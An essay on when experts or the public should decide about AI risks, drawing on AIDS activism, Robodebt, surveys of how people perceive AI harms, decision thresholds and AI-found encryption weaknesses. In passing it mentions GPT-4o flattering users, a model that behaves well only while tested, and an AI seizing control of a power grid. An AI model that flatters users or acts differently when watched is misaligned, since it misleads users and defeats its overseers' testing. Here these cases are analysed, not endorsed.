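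Some researchers already agreed with the activists. In 1983 Alvan Feinstein, a medical professor at Yale, distinguished "fastidious" trials, which use similar patients to get a clear answer, from "pragmatic" ones, which allow for the messiness of ordinary medicine. The activists favored pragmatic trials and contributed evidence about how patients actually behaved.

They also had to learn the science. Mark Harrington, who had been writing film scripts, stayed up one night listing the words he didn't understand, and the list grew into a 50-page glossary for other activists. One virologist recalled that he would have punished a medical student for the errors in Harrington's first lecture to researchers, but he later called Harrington a sophisticated and important contributor.

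By the mid-1990s, activists were full voting members of the committees that oversaw AIDS drug research at the National Institutes of Health. Joubert's summary of *The Construction of Lay Expertise* lists other changes that followed from their involvement, including new ways of regulating drugs and a definition of AIDS that took account of conditions affecting women.

It is less clear whom the activists spoke for. The leading activists were mostly white, middle-class, well-educated men, but the epidemic also affected many women, drug users and people from ethnic minorities. One activist told Epstein, "I never represented people with AIDS. I represented activists." Researchers found it easiest to listen to the activists who knew the most science, but those activists didn't necessarily know the most about the patients missing from the trials.

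### Three years of false debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a much simpler calculation than modern AI does, but it shows what an automated system can miss. From 2016, the government used computers to compare the fortnightly earnings that benefit claimants had reported with their annual income in tax records. If the figures didn't match and the claimant didn't supply other evidence, the system divided the annual income equally among the year's 26 fortnights.

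Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The system would average her annual income of A$26,000 to A$1,000 a fortnight, including the fortnights in which she earned nothing. It would then send her a demand to repay some of her benefits. Only someone who knew when she had worked could see the error, and she would have to prove it herself with old payslips.

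Government lawyers were the first to notice a problem. In 2014, before the scheme began, they advised that averaging income in this way might be unlawful. Claimants noticed the false debts when the letters arrived in large numbers in late 2016, and within weeks they began collecting one another's stories online under the name #NotMyDebt. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the scheme.

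Claimants had been saying for almost three years that the debts raised by Australia's Robodebt scheme were wrong before the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by one of them, Deanna Amato, in November 2019. In 2020 the government promised to refund about 470,000 debts, and in 2023 a royal commission concluded that the scheme had been neither fair nor legal.

Experts could have stopped Robodebt, since the lawyers and Carney had identified the legal flaw. But the lawyers' advice didn't cover how many debts were false or how the letters were affecting people, and claimants could have helped officials find out both. If officials had listened to either group, they would have had a reason to stop years earlier.

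### Losing a chatbot

Chatbot users' complaints have sometimes led a company to act within days. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon posted examples of it flattering them and praising obviously bad ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after completing the release. Some of its testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good and the users who had tried the update liked it.

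OpenAI also said that the update had relied more on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. These ratings had probably contributed to the problem that other user feedback exposed. A rating records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, not whether they later lost their savings on a business idea that ChatGPT had praised.

Four months later OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT without warning. Some users said they had lost a friend. The company restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that he had underestimated how much users valued it. Yet users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had described the same kind of grief two and a half years earlier, in February 2023, when an update changed how their companions behaved. A few researchers had studied such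 losses in the meantime.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) compares harms that people described on Reddit with expert classifications of AI harms. It reports that grief over a discontinued AI companion had no direct equivalent in any of the classifications it reviewed. A company that checked one of these classifications before retiring a model would find no reminder to warn people or let them save their conversations.

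### What each group leaves off its list

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026) surveyed 960 people in the United States for *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*. They wrote 24 short scenarios based on an expert classification of the ways generative AI fails, and eight experts checked them. About half the participants read only what someone was using a chatbot for and said what might go wrong.

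Participants most often mentioned poor-quality answers (27.8 per cent of responses) and invented facts (26.7 per cent). They rarely mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data, though both are common in reported incidents. Malicious use may have come up rarely partly because participants had to imagine themselves as the user in most scenarios. In *Particip-AI* (2024), where researchers asked lay people about misuse and failures separately, manipulation was one of the social harms they named most often.

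People also thought of more kinds of harm when given a concrete situation. Li and colleagues' participants mostly mentioned jobs, creativity and the environment when asked about AI's effects in general, but they mentioned injury when asked about cooking for a friend with a nut allergy. To learn what citizens know about AI, researchers should therefore ask about things citizens do, such as marking homework or applying for a flat.

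Experts have gaps in their knowledge too. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares 37,401 mentions of risk in developers' descriptions of their models with 967 risks that researchers had identified and 869 incidents recorded from news reports. The table shows five of its seven categories as a share of each source's total.

| Type of harm | Developers | Researchers | Recorded incidents |
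|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Bias and technical failures made up about 81 per cent of the risks developers listed, but 51 per cent of the incidents. If the incidents are a fair guide, both developers and researchers paid too little attention to malicious use and misinformation. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15 per cent of incidents.

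The incidents are an imperfect guide, because journalists are more likely to report a deepfake scam than a gradual decline in the quality of work. Researchers' greater interest in social harms may reflect foresight. *Move Fast and Mend Things* likewise reports that Reddit users rarely discussed environmental damage or the concentration of power, since these harms are hard for anyone to connect with a particular product.

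The two comparisons suggest that fraud is a gap in both kinds of list, so adding ordinary citizens to a panel of experts might not fill it. Li and colleagues' participants were mostly satisfied users (93 per cent had used generative AI), and few users would know from experience how a criminal uses the same tool. A grandmother who has sent money to a scammer using an AI imitation of her grandson's voice knows far more about it, as does a bank clerk who deals with such cases every week. A survey of the general public can miss what they know, because it measures common knowledge and [situated knowledge is often rare](#).

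### Harms nobody has experienced

The argument from situated knowledge lacks its most direct evidence, firsthand experience, when a catastrophe is unprecedented. No one has lived through an AI system taking control of a country's power grid and keeping it, for example. The argument also offers little help with dangers that people can't see until it is too late, such as a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it.

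People can still know from experience how an AI harm would affect them. A grid engineer may never have faced an AI-assisted attack, but she knows which substations have no spare transformers and how long the local hospital's generators last. This knowledge helps in estimating how bad an attack would be and in limiting the damage, but it doesn't help much in estimating how likely an advanced model is to attempt one.

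Experience is also a better guide to effects than to causes. Many parents noticed the first signs of their child's autism soon after a measles, mumps and rubella vaccination, and some concluded that the vaccine had caused it. They were right about what they had seen and when, but large studies found no link. Similarly, a user who becomes depressed after months of talking to a chatbot can report both facts but may not be able to tell whether the chatbot caused the depression or whether she talked to it because she was already unhappy.

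Some harms are hard to detect from a single case. A woman rejected for a job by an automated system sees only her own rejection, which might be fair. Finding out whether the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men requires comparing thousands of decisions, which is usually work for statisticians with access to the data.

### Experts without certificates

The sociologists Collins and Evans (2002) argue in *The Third Wave of Science Studies* that the sheep farmers' case has been misread. In their view, the farmers were experts without certificates, a small group whose knowledge was as specialised as the scientists'. They object to the phrase "lay expertise" because a layperson is by definition not an expert. On this reading, Wynne's case shows that two groups of specialists should have worked together, and it gives no reason to consult the public as a whole.

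They illustrate the point with a thought experiment in which some London financiers bought the farms as a weekend retreat just before Chernobyl and kept the farmers on as managers. The financiers would have owned the sheep and had a right to be heard about their property, but the farmers would still have had all the expertise. A stake in a decision is therefore different from useful knowledge about it, although the same people often have both.

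Collins and Evans also explain that the two groups could have combined their knowledge without the farmers mastering radiation science, if the scientists had learned enough about hill farming to understand them. They call this "interactional expertise", meaning enough knowledge of a field to talk usefully with its practitioners but not to do their work. If the scientists wouldn't acquire it, someone else could have translated for the farmers, whereas the AIDS activists acquired this kind of expertise themselves.

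This is a serious problem for anyone who uses these cases to argue for including everybody in decisions about AI. The cases support inviting benefit claimants to help test a benefits system and nurses to help test a medical one, but not holding a referendum on either system.

Collins and Evans's account fits the farmers better than it fits the Robodebt claimants, though. They count experience as expertise only if it involves a skill that not everyone could pick up immediately, and remembering which weeks you worked takes no special skill. The claimants were witnesses rather than experts, and a court that heard only experts would convict many innocent people. Much of what people know about AI systems is what a witness knows, so an organisation that looked only for uncertified experts would still miss it.

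Landemore's doubt about choosing the right people in advance applies here too. Before August 2025, a company looking for people with experience relevant to retiring a chatbot would probably have chosen software engineers. A general invitation to comment lets people raise problems nobody else has thought of.

### Who has to listen

An advocate of expert decisions can accept nearly all of this and propose a complaints channel. People who notice harms would report them, auditors would look for patterns, and experts would still decide what to do. In *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms*, Abercrombie, Benbouzid and colleagues (2024) argue that existing classifications mostly serve practitioners and governments, and propose one that the public could understand and use to report harms.

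If the aim is only to collect information, a well-run reporting system is a good way to do it. It could reach many more people than a citizens' assembly, including the rare person with crucial knowledge, and it could run permanently.

People in charge often receive reports from affected people and do nothing. Robodebt claimants used complaints lines, an ombudsman and a tribunal. The Cumbrian farmers told the scientists in person that the bentonite trial would fail. Both groups had a way to report what they knew, but officials could ignore them with few consequences for themselves.

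The people who got results had some power over those they were talking to. AIDS activists brought more than 1,000 protesters to the Food and Drug Administration in 1988 and to the National Institutes of Health in 1990. They could also influence whether patients joined trials and followed the rules, and researchers needed patients to do both. ChatGPT's users could cancel their subscriptions, and Amato could take the government to court. Collins and Evans concede "a certain naivete" in hoping that translators would be enough to get uncertified experts a hearing.

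These few cases can't show how often power is necessary. They are also famous because the experts were wrong, and cases where officials rightly ignored a mistaken complaint rarely become classic studies. The parents who blamed vaccines had considerable political influence, and it made the public worse informed. OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because its customers wanted it, but that doesn't settle whether the model was good for those who depended on it most.

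Still, the power that helped was usually limited. Amato could force the government to defend its calculation before a judge, but she didn't get to design the benefits system. The AIDS activists had votes on committees where researchers could still outvote them. A regulator could give people affected by AI systems similar power, such as a right to have a decision suspended until someone has checked it, or a rule that a company must publish its answer when a certain number of users report the same harm. Either would make a report harder to ignore without requiring the regulator to assume it was correct.

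## Where expertise should outweigh inclusion

A regulator that has to answer complaints about an AI model must still decide how much evidence of danger it needs before restricting the model. It will permit some dangerous models if it demands very strong evidence, and restrict some harmless ones if it acts on weak evidence. Philosophers of science call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk". The right amount of evidence depends on how bad each error would be, so choosing it is partly a value judgment, even when scientists make the choice.

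The philosopher Richard Rudner wrote in 1953 that we want much stronger evidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles has no defects, because a mistake about the drug could kill people.

### How probable a harm has to be

If officials must either restrict a model or permit it, we can calculate how probable the harm has to be to justify restricting it. Let p be the probability that releasing the model would cause a serious attack. Let L be the loss if officials permit the model and the attack happens, and let C be the loss if they restrict a model that would have done no harm.

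| Decision | Release would cause an attack | Release would be harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | L | 0 | pL |
| Restrict | 0 | C | (1 − p)C |

Restricting the model has the lower expected loss when pL is greater than (1 − p)C. Rearranging this gives the threshold:

p > C / (C + L)

Suppose two security experts agree that the probability of an attack, p, is 5 per cent. One thinks an attack would be 9 times as bad as a needless restriction, so her threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10 per cent, and she would permit the model. Her colleague thinks it would be 99 times as bad, so his threshold is 1 per cent and he would restrict it. Further tests would settle their disagreement only if they moved p above 10 per cent or below 1 per cent.

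People can also disagree about the facts and agree on the policy. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Suppose some restriction would remove the whole risk. The restriction would be justified on the experts' figure if extinction were more than about 32 times as bad as a needless restriction, and on the superforecasters' figure if extinction were more than about 262 times as bad. Anyone who thinks extinction is more than 262 times as bad can support the restriction without deciding which group forecasts better.

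Experts cannot determine the cost of caution (C) and the loss from an attack (L) by measurement alone. Someone has to compare a software company's lost revenue with a patient's death, and decide whether it matters that the company would pay for caution while the patient would suffer from an attack. Minimising expected loss is also a choice, because it treats the certain loss of ten lives and a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 10,000 as equally bad. Many people would give up more to avoid the catastrophe.

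*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) uses expected harm to set its proposed limits on dangerous AI capabilities. For biological risks, it still lacks experts' estimates of how much AI would help an attacker at each stage. Those estimates would improve the estimated probability of harm, but they would not determine how much expected harm a regulator should tolerate.

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) explains that organisations should define acceptable risk, and the basis for judging it, before they assess a system. Many AI developers look at marginal risk, the risk a model adds to a baseline, but they use different baselines. Suppose the yearly chance of a major attack on a power grid is 1 per cent without AI, 4 per cent with the models already on sale, and 6 per cent if a company releases its new model. The increase is 2 percentage points compared with existing models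 and 5 points compared with no AI, so if the limit is 4 points, the choice of baseline determines whether the company may release the model.

The models already on sale seem the right baseline for judging a single release, because withholding the new model would not remove them. But if five companies in turn each add 2 percentage points to the yearly risk, it rises from 4 per cent to 14 per cent even though no company exceeds the limit.

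### Values in the test results

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey argued in reply to Rudner in 1956 that scientists can avoid such value judgments by reporting probabilities and leaving decisions to others. On this view, engineers would report p, and the public or its representatives would choose the threshold.

That would be better than announcing that a model is "safe", but engineers would still have to make some value judgments. Suppose they try 300 representative jailbreaks and none succeeds. They can rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence, the usual level, but only a rate above about 2.3 per cent with 99.9 per cent confidence. If the regulator's limit is 2 per cent, the model passes at 95 per cent confidence but fails at 99.9 per cent.

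The engineers could report both figures, as Jeffrey would presumably have wanted, but they can't do this for every choice they make. If a model gives an attacker half of a working program, someone has to decide whether the safeguards failed. The philosopher Heather Douglas described a similar problem in 2000 in research on dioxin, a toxic chemical. Three groups of pathologists had examined the same slides of rat livers over the years and reported different numbers of cancers. The more borderline cases a pathologist counts as cancer, the more dangerous the chemical looks.

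Technical guidance on AI sometimes makes such a judgment openly. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) advises people setting thresholds to err on the side of safety because they have so little data. This is sensible if L is much larger than C, but the lack of data does not show that it is. Experts who state such preferences at least let others disagree. The engineers would do the same by publishing their rule for half-successful attacks and reporting how the result would change under a stricter one.

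### Citizens set the aims and experts find the means

The political philosopher Thomas Christiano proposed a division of labour in *The Rule of the Many* (1996). Citizens choose society's aims and how to trade them off against each other, while legislators, officials and experts work out how to achieve them. A passenger can similarly tell a taxi driver where to go without knowing how to drive.

Philip Kitcher, a philosopher of science, proposed something similar for research in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001). In "well-ordered science", researchers pursue the questions that representatives of different outlooks would choose after learning from experts and from one another. Kitcher rejects putting research to a vote of people who haven't had this discussion. But he says the discussion need not take place, as long as research follows the priorities it would have produced. This makes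 his standard easier to apply to science, but someone still has to guess what the discussion would have concluded, and an AI company could easily guess that it would have favored the company's own plans.

If a model may help attackers, citizens could decide that no release should raise the yearly chance of a regional blackout by more than one in a thousand, and that small hospitals deserve as much protection as banks. Security experts would then choose among staged release, vetted access and other measures. Citizens would not have to learn how the attacks work, and everyone would have a standard for judging the experts.

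But the means chosen for one aim can affect others. A company could catch more attackers by having staff read users' conversations. An engineer whose task is to prevent blackouts might choose this, even though some users ask the same model about their illnesses and debts. If the citizens discussed only blackouts, the engineer has decided how much privacy to give up for security without asking them.

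People also learn what they want by seeing what they would have to give up for it. Someone who first demands no risk at all may change her mind when she hears that the withheld model could find flaws in her hospital's software. And even after citizens have agreed on a risk limit of one in a thousand, the experts still have to decide how sure they must be that a measure meets it, which again raises the problem of inductive risk.

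In later work, Christiano suggested that experts can act as a filter that stops politicians from basing policy on claims the relevant scientists reject. He also relied on people who understand part of a specialist's field and can explain it to others. This seems a good protection against bad science, but it protects less well against the engineer who reads users' conversations, because the science behind that choice could be sound.

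The division of labour is still a useful starting point if experts have to return to the public when a choice of means would harm something citizens care about. Experts can choose the programming language for a monitoring system without asking an assembly, but an assembly or legislature should hear about the monitoring before it begins.

### Why knowing more does not entitle anyone to rule

Experts could reply that they would handle the aims better too. Estlund's answer begins by separating three claims in the argument for epistocracy:

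1. Political questions have better and worse answers.
2. Some people know those answers better than others.
3. Those people should therefore have authority over the rest.

Estlund accepts that some people know the better answers, but he calls the step from knowing better to having authority the expert/boss fallacy. A doctor may know what her neighbour ought to eat, but this doesn't entitle her to decide what he eats. Reasonable people could also doubt any proposed list of the wise, because educated people may share a bias that does more harm than their education does good. A group chosen for its knowledge of machine learning, for example, would consist largely of people whose careers depend on AI.

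An epistemic democrat needs some argument of this kind because, as *The Epistemic Value of Democratic Deliberation* points out, any reason to care about the quality of decisions is also a reason to consider giving them to the few people who would decide best. The chapter also raises a problem for egalitarians who reject expert rule because it denies people equal status. They have to explain why an equal vote matters more than the other inequalities that voting may leave in place. If most voters were content with an automated system that wrongly refused benefits to a small minority, an expert panel that stopped it might treat people more equally than the vote did.

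Estlund's argument still allows a legislature to ask experts to settle a particular question, provided that the legislature can take the task back.

Lafont's objection to blind deference helps identify which of these arrangements are acceptable. A citizen has some grounds to trust an agency if it publishes its reasons, a court can overrule it, and elected representatives can dismiss its head. Without such controls her deference is blind, as is deference to a mini-public whose decisions are final.

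Lafont also argues that shortcuts often fail to produce the better results meant to justify them. Most policies work only if citizens do their part, so a government can't get much better results by bypassing citizens' beliefs. For example, a software patch protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it, and a manager who distrusts the agency recommending the patch may delay installing it.

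Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, argues that broader and deeper public participation is the wrong way to make AI more democratic. Himmelreich objects that participation uses a lot of resources and so leads to injustices of its own, duplicates existing institutions, and creates new moral oversights. Himmelreich also denies that participation answers a genuine demand for legitimacy or is the right response to the injustices that lead people to call for it.

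The time that participation takes is a serious problem. The Swiss citizens' assembly took four days, which someone with two jobs could not spend on every new model. But the argument that inclusion duplicates existing institutions depends on how well those institutions work. Australian claimants eventually stopped Robodebt through the courts, but Americans cannot easily challenge a framework for covered frontier models that they are not allowed to read.

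Himmelreich would instead make administrative and executive decisions more democratic. Published reasons, hearings and rights of appeal would be ways to do this, and would also make deference better informed. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don’t Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to eight sceptical arguments that they consider misconceptions, and note that people still disagree about what "democratizing AI" means. If the phrase includes better control of agencies, Himmelreich supports it too.

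### Moral experts and moral uncertainty

If we could identify the people who know best what is right, a company might ask them how its AI should behave. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) compare this with asking everyone the AI affects.

The case for asking the public often starts from the observation that reasonable people disagree about which considerations matter, how much they matter, and whether such questions have correct answers. So nobody can justify a rule for an AI system just by proving it right. Supporters of democracy hope to justify it politically instead, by giving the people who must live with the rule a say.

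Doubt about whether moral truths exist is a problem for anyone who also claims that voters tend to find the right answer. A democrat who uses this doubt to argue against moral experts, and then relies on Condorcet's theorem, is assuming that there are moral truths for voters to find. Steingrüber and Baum call this a possible tension.

A citizen can favour a vote on the acceptable level of risk even if she is unsure that a correct level exists. If one exists, a large vote might find it, and if none does, moral experts can't know it either and a vote is still a fair way to choose. But her epistemic argument requires a reason to think that, if there is a correct answer, voters will find it more often than moral experts would. Nobody has a record of moral judgments scored for accuracy that would allow this comparison, so fairness supports a vote better than accuracy does.

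Moral experts don't need certainty either. Steingrüber and Baum mention a rule for weighing moral theories according to how plausible people find them. Suppose an adviser gives 60 per cent credence to a theory on which releasing a model is worth +10, and 40 per cent to one on which it is worth −30. The total is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6, so she should advise against the release, even though she thinks releasing the model is probably right. It is hard to choose the percentages and to put both theories on one scale, and people who disagree about the release will probably disagree about these numbers too.

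Steingrüber and Baum think the most promising argument for democracy is about coercion. If your AI assistant won't buy meat for you, whoever chose its rules has limited what you can do. But this coerces you only if you can't easily buy the meat yourself or switch to another assistant. A government could therefore prevent much of this coercion without a vote on the rules, by making sure people can choose between differently designed systems.

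Letting users switch to another product works for a shopping assistant but not for a model that may help attackers. If an attack cuts power to a hospital, its patients can't protect themselves by choosing another chatbot. The case for a public decision is therefore much stronger when an AI system endangers people who don't use it.

Democratic procedures also have to start from values that some people may reject, such as equality between voters. And if people agree on very little, what they agree on may not be enough to guide an AI system. Steingrüber and Baum conclude that combining expert judgment with public participation may be best, at least in some contexts. In one version, the public would list the considerations that matter, and experts would add any that people had missed. This would suit identifying who could be harmed by a release, since both users and experts overlook important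 harms.

### When experts should decide

Five conditions strengthen the case for giving a question to experts:

1. Other people can check the answer.
2. The experts have a good record on questions of the same kind.
3. The question takes technical skill that nobody can teach in a few days.
4. The experts gain nothing from giving one answer instead of another.
5. It would be dangerous to share the relevant information widely.

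When others can check an expert's answer, they don't have to accept it on authority alone. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) gives two examples from attacks that AI found on encryption schemes. An attack on a weaker version of a scheme called HAWK runs in a few hours, so anyone can run the code and see whether it recovers the secret keys. A subtler result about AES, a widely used cipher, is harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof, but experts often still have to check that the theorem means what people think it means.

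One working jailbreak proves that an AI model's safeguards can fail, no matter who found it or why, but no single demonstration proves that they will hold. We therefore have to rely much more on experts' honesty and skill when they tell us a model is safe than when they show us that it isn't.

When nobody can check an expert's answer yet, the expert's good record can partly substitute for checking it. The record has to be on similar questions, because forecasters who were right about benchmarks may have no special insight into catastrophes.

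Technical difficulty is a weaker reason to defer to experts than it first seems, because experts can explain some things quickly. Participants in the short forum on AI glasses learned what frontier AI was, but little about how models work. A mini-public can probably learn enough to compare two release plans that experts have described, but it can't learn to test a model's safeguards in a weekend.

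How much a conflict of interest matters depends on what the expert concludes. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is unsafe. If an independent reviewer who is right 80 per cent of the time calls it safe, that chance falls to about 2.7 per cent. Now suppose the reviewer works for the developer and calls 95 per cent of safe models safe, but also 60 per cent of unsafe ones. The same verdict then lowers the chance only to about 6.6 per cent. A regulator whose threshold is 5 per cent could permit the model on the independent reviewer's verdict but not on the employee's.

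But if the employee calls the model unsafe, the chance that it is unsafe rises to about 47 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if the independent reviewer gives the same warning. A warning from an employee who rarely raises false alarms against his own employer deserves particular attention.

Dangerous information makes it riskier to include more people, but unlike the other four reasons, it does not make experts' judgment any better. It therefore supports restricting who sees the information and leaves open who should choose the aims or the acceptable level of risk.

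The table applies the conditions to the release of a model that may help attackers.

| Question | How well the conditions hold | Who should have the most influence |
|---|---|---|
| Does this jailbreak work? | Anyone with the skill can check | Whoever can demonstrate it |
| How much faster could criminals break into a network? | Tests give a partial answer; details may be dangerous | Security researchers independent of the developer |
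| When will rivals match the model? | Events will show; some forecasters have good records | Forecasters with good records |
| Who would be harmed, and how badly? | Much of the knowledge is not technical | People who run or depend on the systems, with security experts |
| Which release plan would work best? | Nobody can be sure before trying it | Experts, after others have proposed and criticised options |
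| How much risk is acceptable? | No agreed test and no record of success | The public and its elected representatives |

A government that followed this table would let experts determine whether a jailbreak works, but not how many failures people should tolerate. The release plan is the hardest case because it combines predictions that require expertise with choices about whom to protect. Security researchers could estimate how many attacks a two-week head start for defenders would prevent. A hospital manager who needs six weeks to install a repair could tell them that two weeks would leave her patients exposed. The legislature could then decide whether everyone else should wait until her hospital is ready.

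If decisions like these had to pass through six groups, a government could easily spend months on them. But it doesn't need to repeat all the work for every model. The public could decide in advance how much risk is acceptable, and experts could apply that limit to each release, with someone able to challenge them if they applied it badly.

### Secret weaknesses in encryption

The argument about dangerous information became a practical dispute in December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics of some of the encryption that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which are meant to withstand quantum computers. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government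 and consulted it about what to disclose. They had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods.

Shafi Goldwasser, a leading cryptographer, had argued a day earlier in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slower research. She wants researchers who make a dangerous discovery to give defenders time to respond. But she argues that people come to trust encryption when it withstands open attempts to break it, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, so she has a stake in the subject, but others can assess her argument without relying on her word.

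Anthropic and OpenAI agree with much of this, and cite Goldwasser's essay in their statement. Her objection applies more directly to what the National Security Agency (NSA), the main US code-breaking agency, reportedly asked them to do. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, cites unnamed sources who said Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused AI-powered cryptography research at the agency's request. It also reports that the NSA was considering requiring security clearances and a first look at any significant findings. The companies' statement mentions no pause, and VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, writes that it is unclear whether all the companies complied.

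The case for secrecy is strongest for the attack methods. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. If they are right, a published method might help a hostile government break the encryption before banks and hospitals replace their systems, and most citizens could do nothing useful with the details.

It is harder to say whether the government should name the affected algorithms. Naming them would show attackers where to look and defenders what to replace first. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how people tried to work out from clues which algorithms were affected. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both main kinds of web encryption were. The security expert Bruce Schneier passed on a report that one widely used algorithm was broken in the cryptographers'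 sense. Christopher Soghoian, an independent cybersecurity expert, worries that panic will lead to rushed upgrades that take important systems offline.

Outside experts could contribute much more when they could see the evidence. On 30 November Anthropic published separate findings about the mathematics behind the new post-quantum standards, and cryptographers soon assessed them as interesting but no threat to encryption in use. This supports Soghoian's recommendation to brief some independent cryptographers on the secret findings and let them tell the public what they safely can. It doesn't mean that the companies should have published the secret findings, because the ones Anthropic published were safer to release.

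He would also have NIST, the agency that sets civilian encryption standards, replace the NSA as the government's voice on this issue. The NSA both protects American systems and breaks into foreign ones, so it may benefit from a weakness others haven't repaired. In this case it urged owners of classified systems to replace vulnerable encryption faster, which counts against the suspicion that it wanted to keep the weaknesses for its own use. But outsiders can't tell whether it already knew about them.

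Keeping a discovery secret is useful only until someone else makes it. Two companies found the weaknesses separately, which suggests that others could, and Soghoian says "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math." Both companies plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. One of Reuters' sources mentioned estimates that Chinese models are 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, a Chinese laboratory might find the weaknesses before many organisations have replaced the old encryption. Withholding the methods could still delay other attackers. A pause in research does less to protect those organisations, and it stops American researchers from finding further weaknesses that defenders need to know about.

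OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct this research and who sees the results. An elected government has a better claim to decide this than a company does. But VandeHei compares the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime", and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and has not made clear why it keeps this regulation hidden. VandeHei still calls the handling of the encryption problem smart.

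The government could publish who may stop a research project, on what grounds and for how long, without helping anyone break a code. Judges and members of Congress with security clearances could review individual decisions, with advice from cryptographers who work for neither the companies nor the NSA. Citizens would still not see the evidence, but their trust in a decision would not have to depend entirely on the people who made it.

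## How long deliberation takes and when it is worth waiting for

The US government barred foreigners from using Fable 5 three days after its release, before any citizens' assembly could have met. Such cases don't show that AI always moves too fast for public deliberation, as defenders of expert shortcuts claim, because many other decisions are less urgent. When a decision can wait, we have to weigh the benefits of deliberation against the harm from delay.

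Let e0 be the chance of a wrong decision without deliberation, e1 the chance with it, and L the loss from a wrong decision. Let d be the cost of each month's delay and t the number of months that deliberation takes. Deciding at once has an expected loss of e0 × L. Deliberating first has an expected loss of e1 × L, plus d × t for the delay. Deliberation is therefore worth waiting for when:

(e0 − e1) × L > d × t

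Suppose officials would decide wrongly 30 per cent of the time on their own and 22 per cent of the time after hearing from a public panel. If we set the loss from a wrong decision at 100, the panel reduces the expected loss by 0.08 × 100, or 8. It is then worth waiting up to eight months for the panel if each month of delay adds a loss of 1, but less than three months if each adds 3.

The arguments about diversity and expertise concern the size of e0 − e1. Landemore expects deliberation among ordinary people to reduce errors a good deal. Brennan expects it to reduce them very little or even to add some, in which case no delay is worthwhile, however little harm it does. Nobody has measured the difference for AI policy, but we can work out how large it would have to be to justify a delay. With L at 100 and d at 1, a process that takes 14 months has to reduce the chance of error by more than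 14 percentage points, while one that takes six weeks has to reduce it by only about 1.5. Someone who doubts that the public adds much could still support the six-week process.

The gain also depends on whether anyone acts on the result. If officials ignore the panel half the time, the expected saving falls from 8 to 4, and so does the number of months worth waiting when d is 1. In a study of 289 cases by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found data on what happened to the recommendations in 55. Public authorities had carried out more than half of the recommendations in 76 per cent of these 55 cases and none in 11 per cent. These figures may overstate how often authorities act, because an authority that ignored its panel may have had little interest in keeping track. The citizens' assemblies on AI have had less visible influence so far.

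### What makes waiting expensive

L is larger for a decision that nobody can reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers if something goes wrong, but it can't take back weights it has published. If publishing the weights raises L from 100 to 500, the same eight-point improvement reduces the expected loss by 40, so waiting up to 13 months is worthwhile even when each month adds 3 to the loss.

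Emergency powers can be just as hard to reverse. A government that starts monitoring everyone's conversations with AI models may continue long after the emergency ends. Acting quickly can therefore cause irreversible mistakes, so the possibility of such mistakes is a poor general argument for haste. It supports haste only when delay itself could do irreversible harm, which would also raise d.

The harm from delay, d, depends on what happens in the meantime. If a company withholds its model while a panel meets, users go without the benefits. If the model stays on sale, d includes the harm from any attacks it makes possible during those months. The company and a hospital's patients may therefore disagree about d even if they agree on every forecast.

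Deliberating too long can also make the decision pointless. Giving defenders a head start achieves little once criminals can get the same abilities from another developer. If a rival will release an equally capable model in five months, a panel that reports in the sixth month is too late to make much difference, even if each month of waiting did little harm.

Competition accounts for much of the pressure. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower improvement of AI models, and Altman agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang explain why neither company simply slowed down by comparing the AI race to a hunt in which everyone must stay in position to catch a stag. Each hunter would prefer a share of the stag but will chase a hare if he expects the others to leave. Similarly, a company would gain from a shared slowdown but fears slowing down alone.

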